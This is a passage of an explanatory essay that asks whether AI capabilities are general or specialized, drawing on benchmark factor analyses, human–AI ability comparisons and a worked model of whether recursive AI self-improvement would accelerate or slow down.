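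The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to put people and machines on one scale but found that no single number could describe both. According to *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), most people get nearly perfect scores on some abstract visual puzzles but do little better than chance on difficult science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. The lab therefore estimated four separate abilities and compared the best models of August 2026 with groups ranging from average people to committees of experts.

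| Ability | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every group, including committees of experts |
| Long tasks, such as software projects | About level with skilled people who are not specialists |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people but below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody had tested recent models on them |

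These estimates are uncertain. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and test, and in four of their ten runs the best models ranked below the average person on abstract puzzles. The science tests also reward remembering facts from a whole field, which is easier for a machine than for a person. But the uneven pattern is hard to dismiss and supports Kelly's view that a single ranking of people and machines would be misleading.

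Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI's abilities to remain uneven. They think people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI is designed differently from the brain. They consider "savant" systems, which combine superhuman abilities with serious weaknesses, much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms people in virtually all intellectual tasks. The idea of savant systems comes from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that anyone waiting for AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard.

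The forecast is plausible, but it leaves open how large or important the remaining human advantages will be. The Policy Lab projects that AI would pass even the top human performers on abstract puzzles by mid-2028 if recent trends continued. A savant system could also have enormous effects. For example, one that couldn't fold laundry could still start Good's loop if its strengths included AI research.

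### Is anything general being scaled?

The argument against superintelligence is that nobody can scale up general intelligence because it doesn't exist. Researchers have looked for something like it in AI by treating models like people taking a set of mental tests. As with people, models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, which falls only to 0.68 when the two are in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Haznitrama and colleagues found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports 79% for 96 versions of recent models on 12 benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five. In people, one factor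 usually accounts for 40% to 60%.

Much of this is less impressive than it looks. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, just as ten-year-olds are better than five-year-olds, which is why Spearman had to adjust his schoolboys' results for age. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to be confident that there was a real drop. Models also learn from much the same text by much the same methods, and companies train them with well-known benchmarks in mind, so they are not independent in the way people are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found a factor with 72% of the shared variance that looked like a stand-in for model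 size. A different analysis, which allowed for scores rising in an S-shaped curve as models grow, split it into factors with 41%, 36% and 14%, so the number of abilities depends partly on the method.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves and raises performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so companies pay to improve each one. The scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI found a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, a second, weaker pattern in the scores, which it named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. At the time, those models were very good at long computer tasks but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which suggests that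 work on one skill didn't automatically improve the others.

The argument would fail even in a contingent world, because engineers don't scale up general intelligence directly. They increase the size of a network and the amount of data and computing power used to train it, all of which exist. Scores on many different tests have gone up, whether the result is one broad ability or hundreds of narrow ones. In a contingent world, progress would take more resources, because every improvement would need its own data and training.

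### What an argument against an intelligence explosion would need

An intelligence explosion requires machines that are good at designing AI, and each improvement has to lead quickly to the next. Even if human intelligence is specialized, it doesn't follow that either condition will fail, so specialization alone doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

One possible premise, that machines can't become better than people at AI research, fits poorly with the claim that human minds work well only on ancestral problems. People did not evolve to do AI research, so if that claim is right, they should be fairly easy to beat at it. LeCun's doubts about current systems have a different basis. On the December 2025 podcast, as The Decoder reports, he called predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional" because he thinks language models can't cope with the complexity of the real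 world. The paper he co-wrote adds that the errors of such models multiply. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, an answer with 100 steps has a 37% chance of being entirely correct, and one with 1,000 steps has almost no chance. The calculation assumes that the system never corrects a mistake, and the long proofs that AI produced in 2026 show that this assumption can fail. The argument also applies to only one kind of machine, and LeCun hopes to build a better kind.

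A more promising premise is that the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and the first generation takes 12 months to design its successor. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how much more work each new generation requires.

| Generation | Time to design the next one if the work grows by half each time | If the work triples each time |
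|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 18 months |
| Third | 6.8 months | 27 months |
| Fourth | 5.1 months | 40.5 months |
| Fifth | 3.8 months | 60.8 months |

In the middle column, progress accelerates until it meets a physical limit, while in the last column it slows down even though each generation is more capable than the one before. We can only tell which column is closer to the truth from evidence about AI research, not from how evolution shaped the human mind.

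A critic could also accept that AI will improve quickly at AI research but deny that the gains would spread to medicine, engineering or politics. Separate abilities would matter most here, because if every skill needs its own data and training, a system that is brilliant at designing AI might remain ordinary at everything else for some time. But collecting data and training specialists is part of AI research, so the same system could do much of that work too. The critic would have to show that some of this work can't be sped up, perhaps because the data comes only from slow experiments on patients or materials.

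Chollet and Kelly already have such a premise, since both hold that progress depends on much besides intelligence. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than its designers may still have to wait for a chip factory to be built or a month-long training run to finish. How much such delays matter depends on factories, computers and experiments, not on whether human intelligence is specialized or general.
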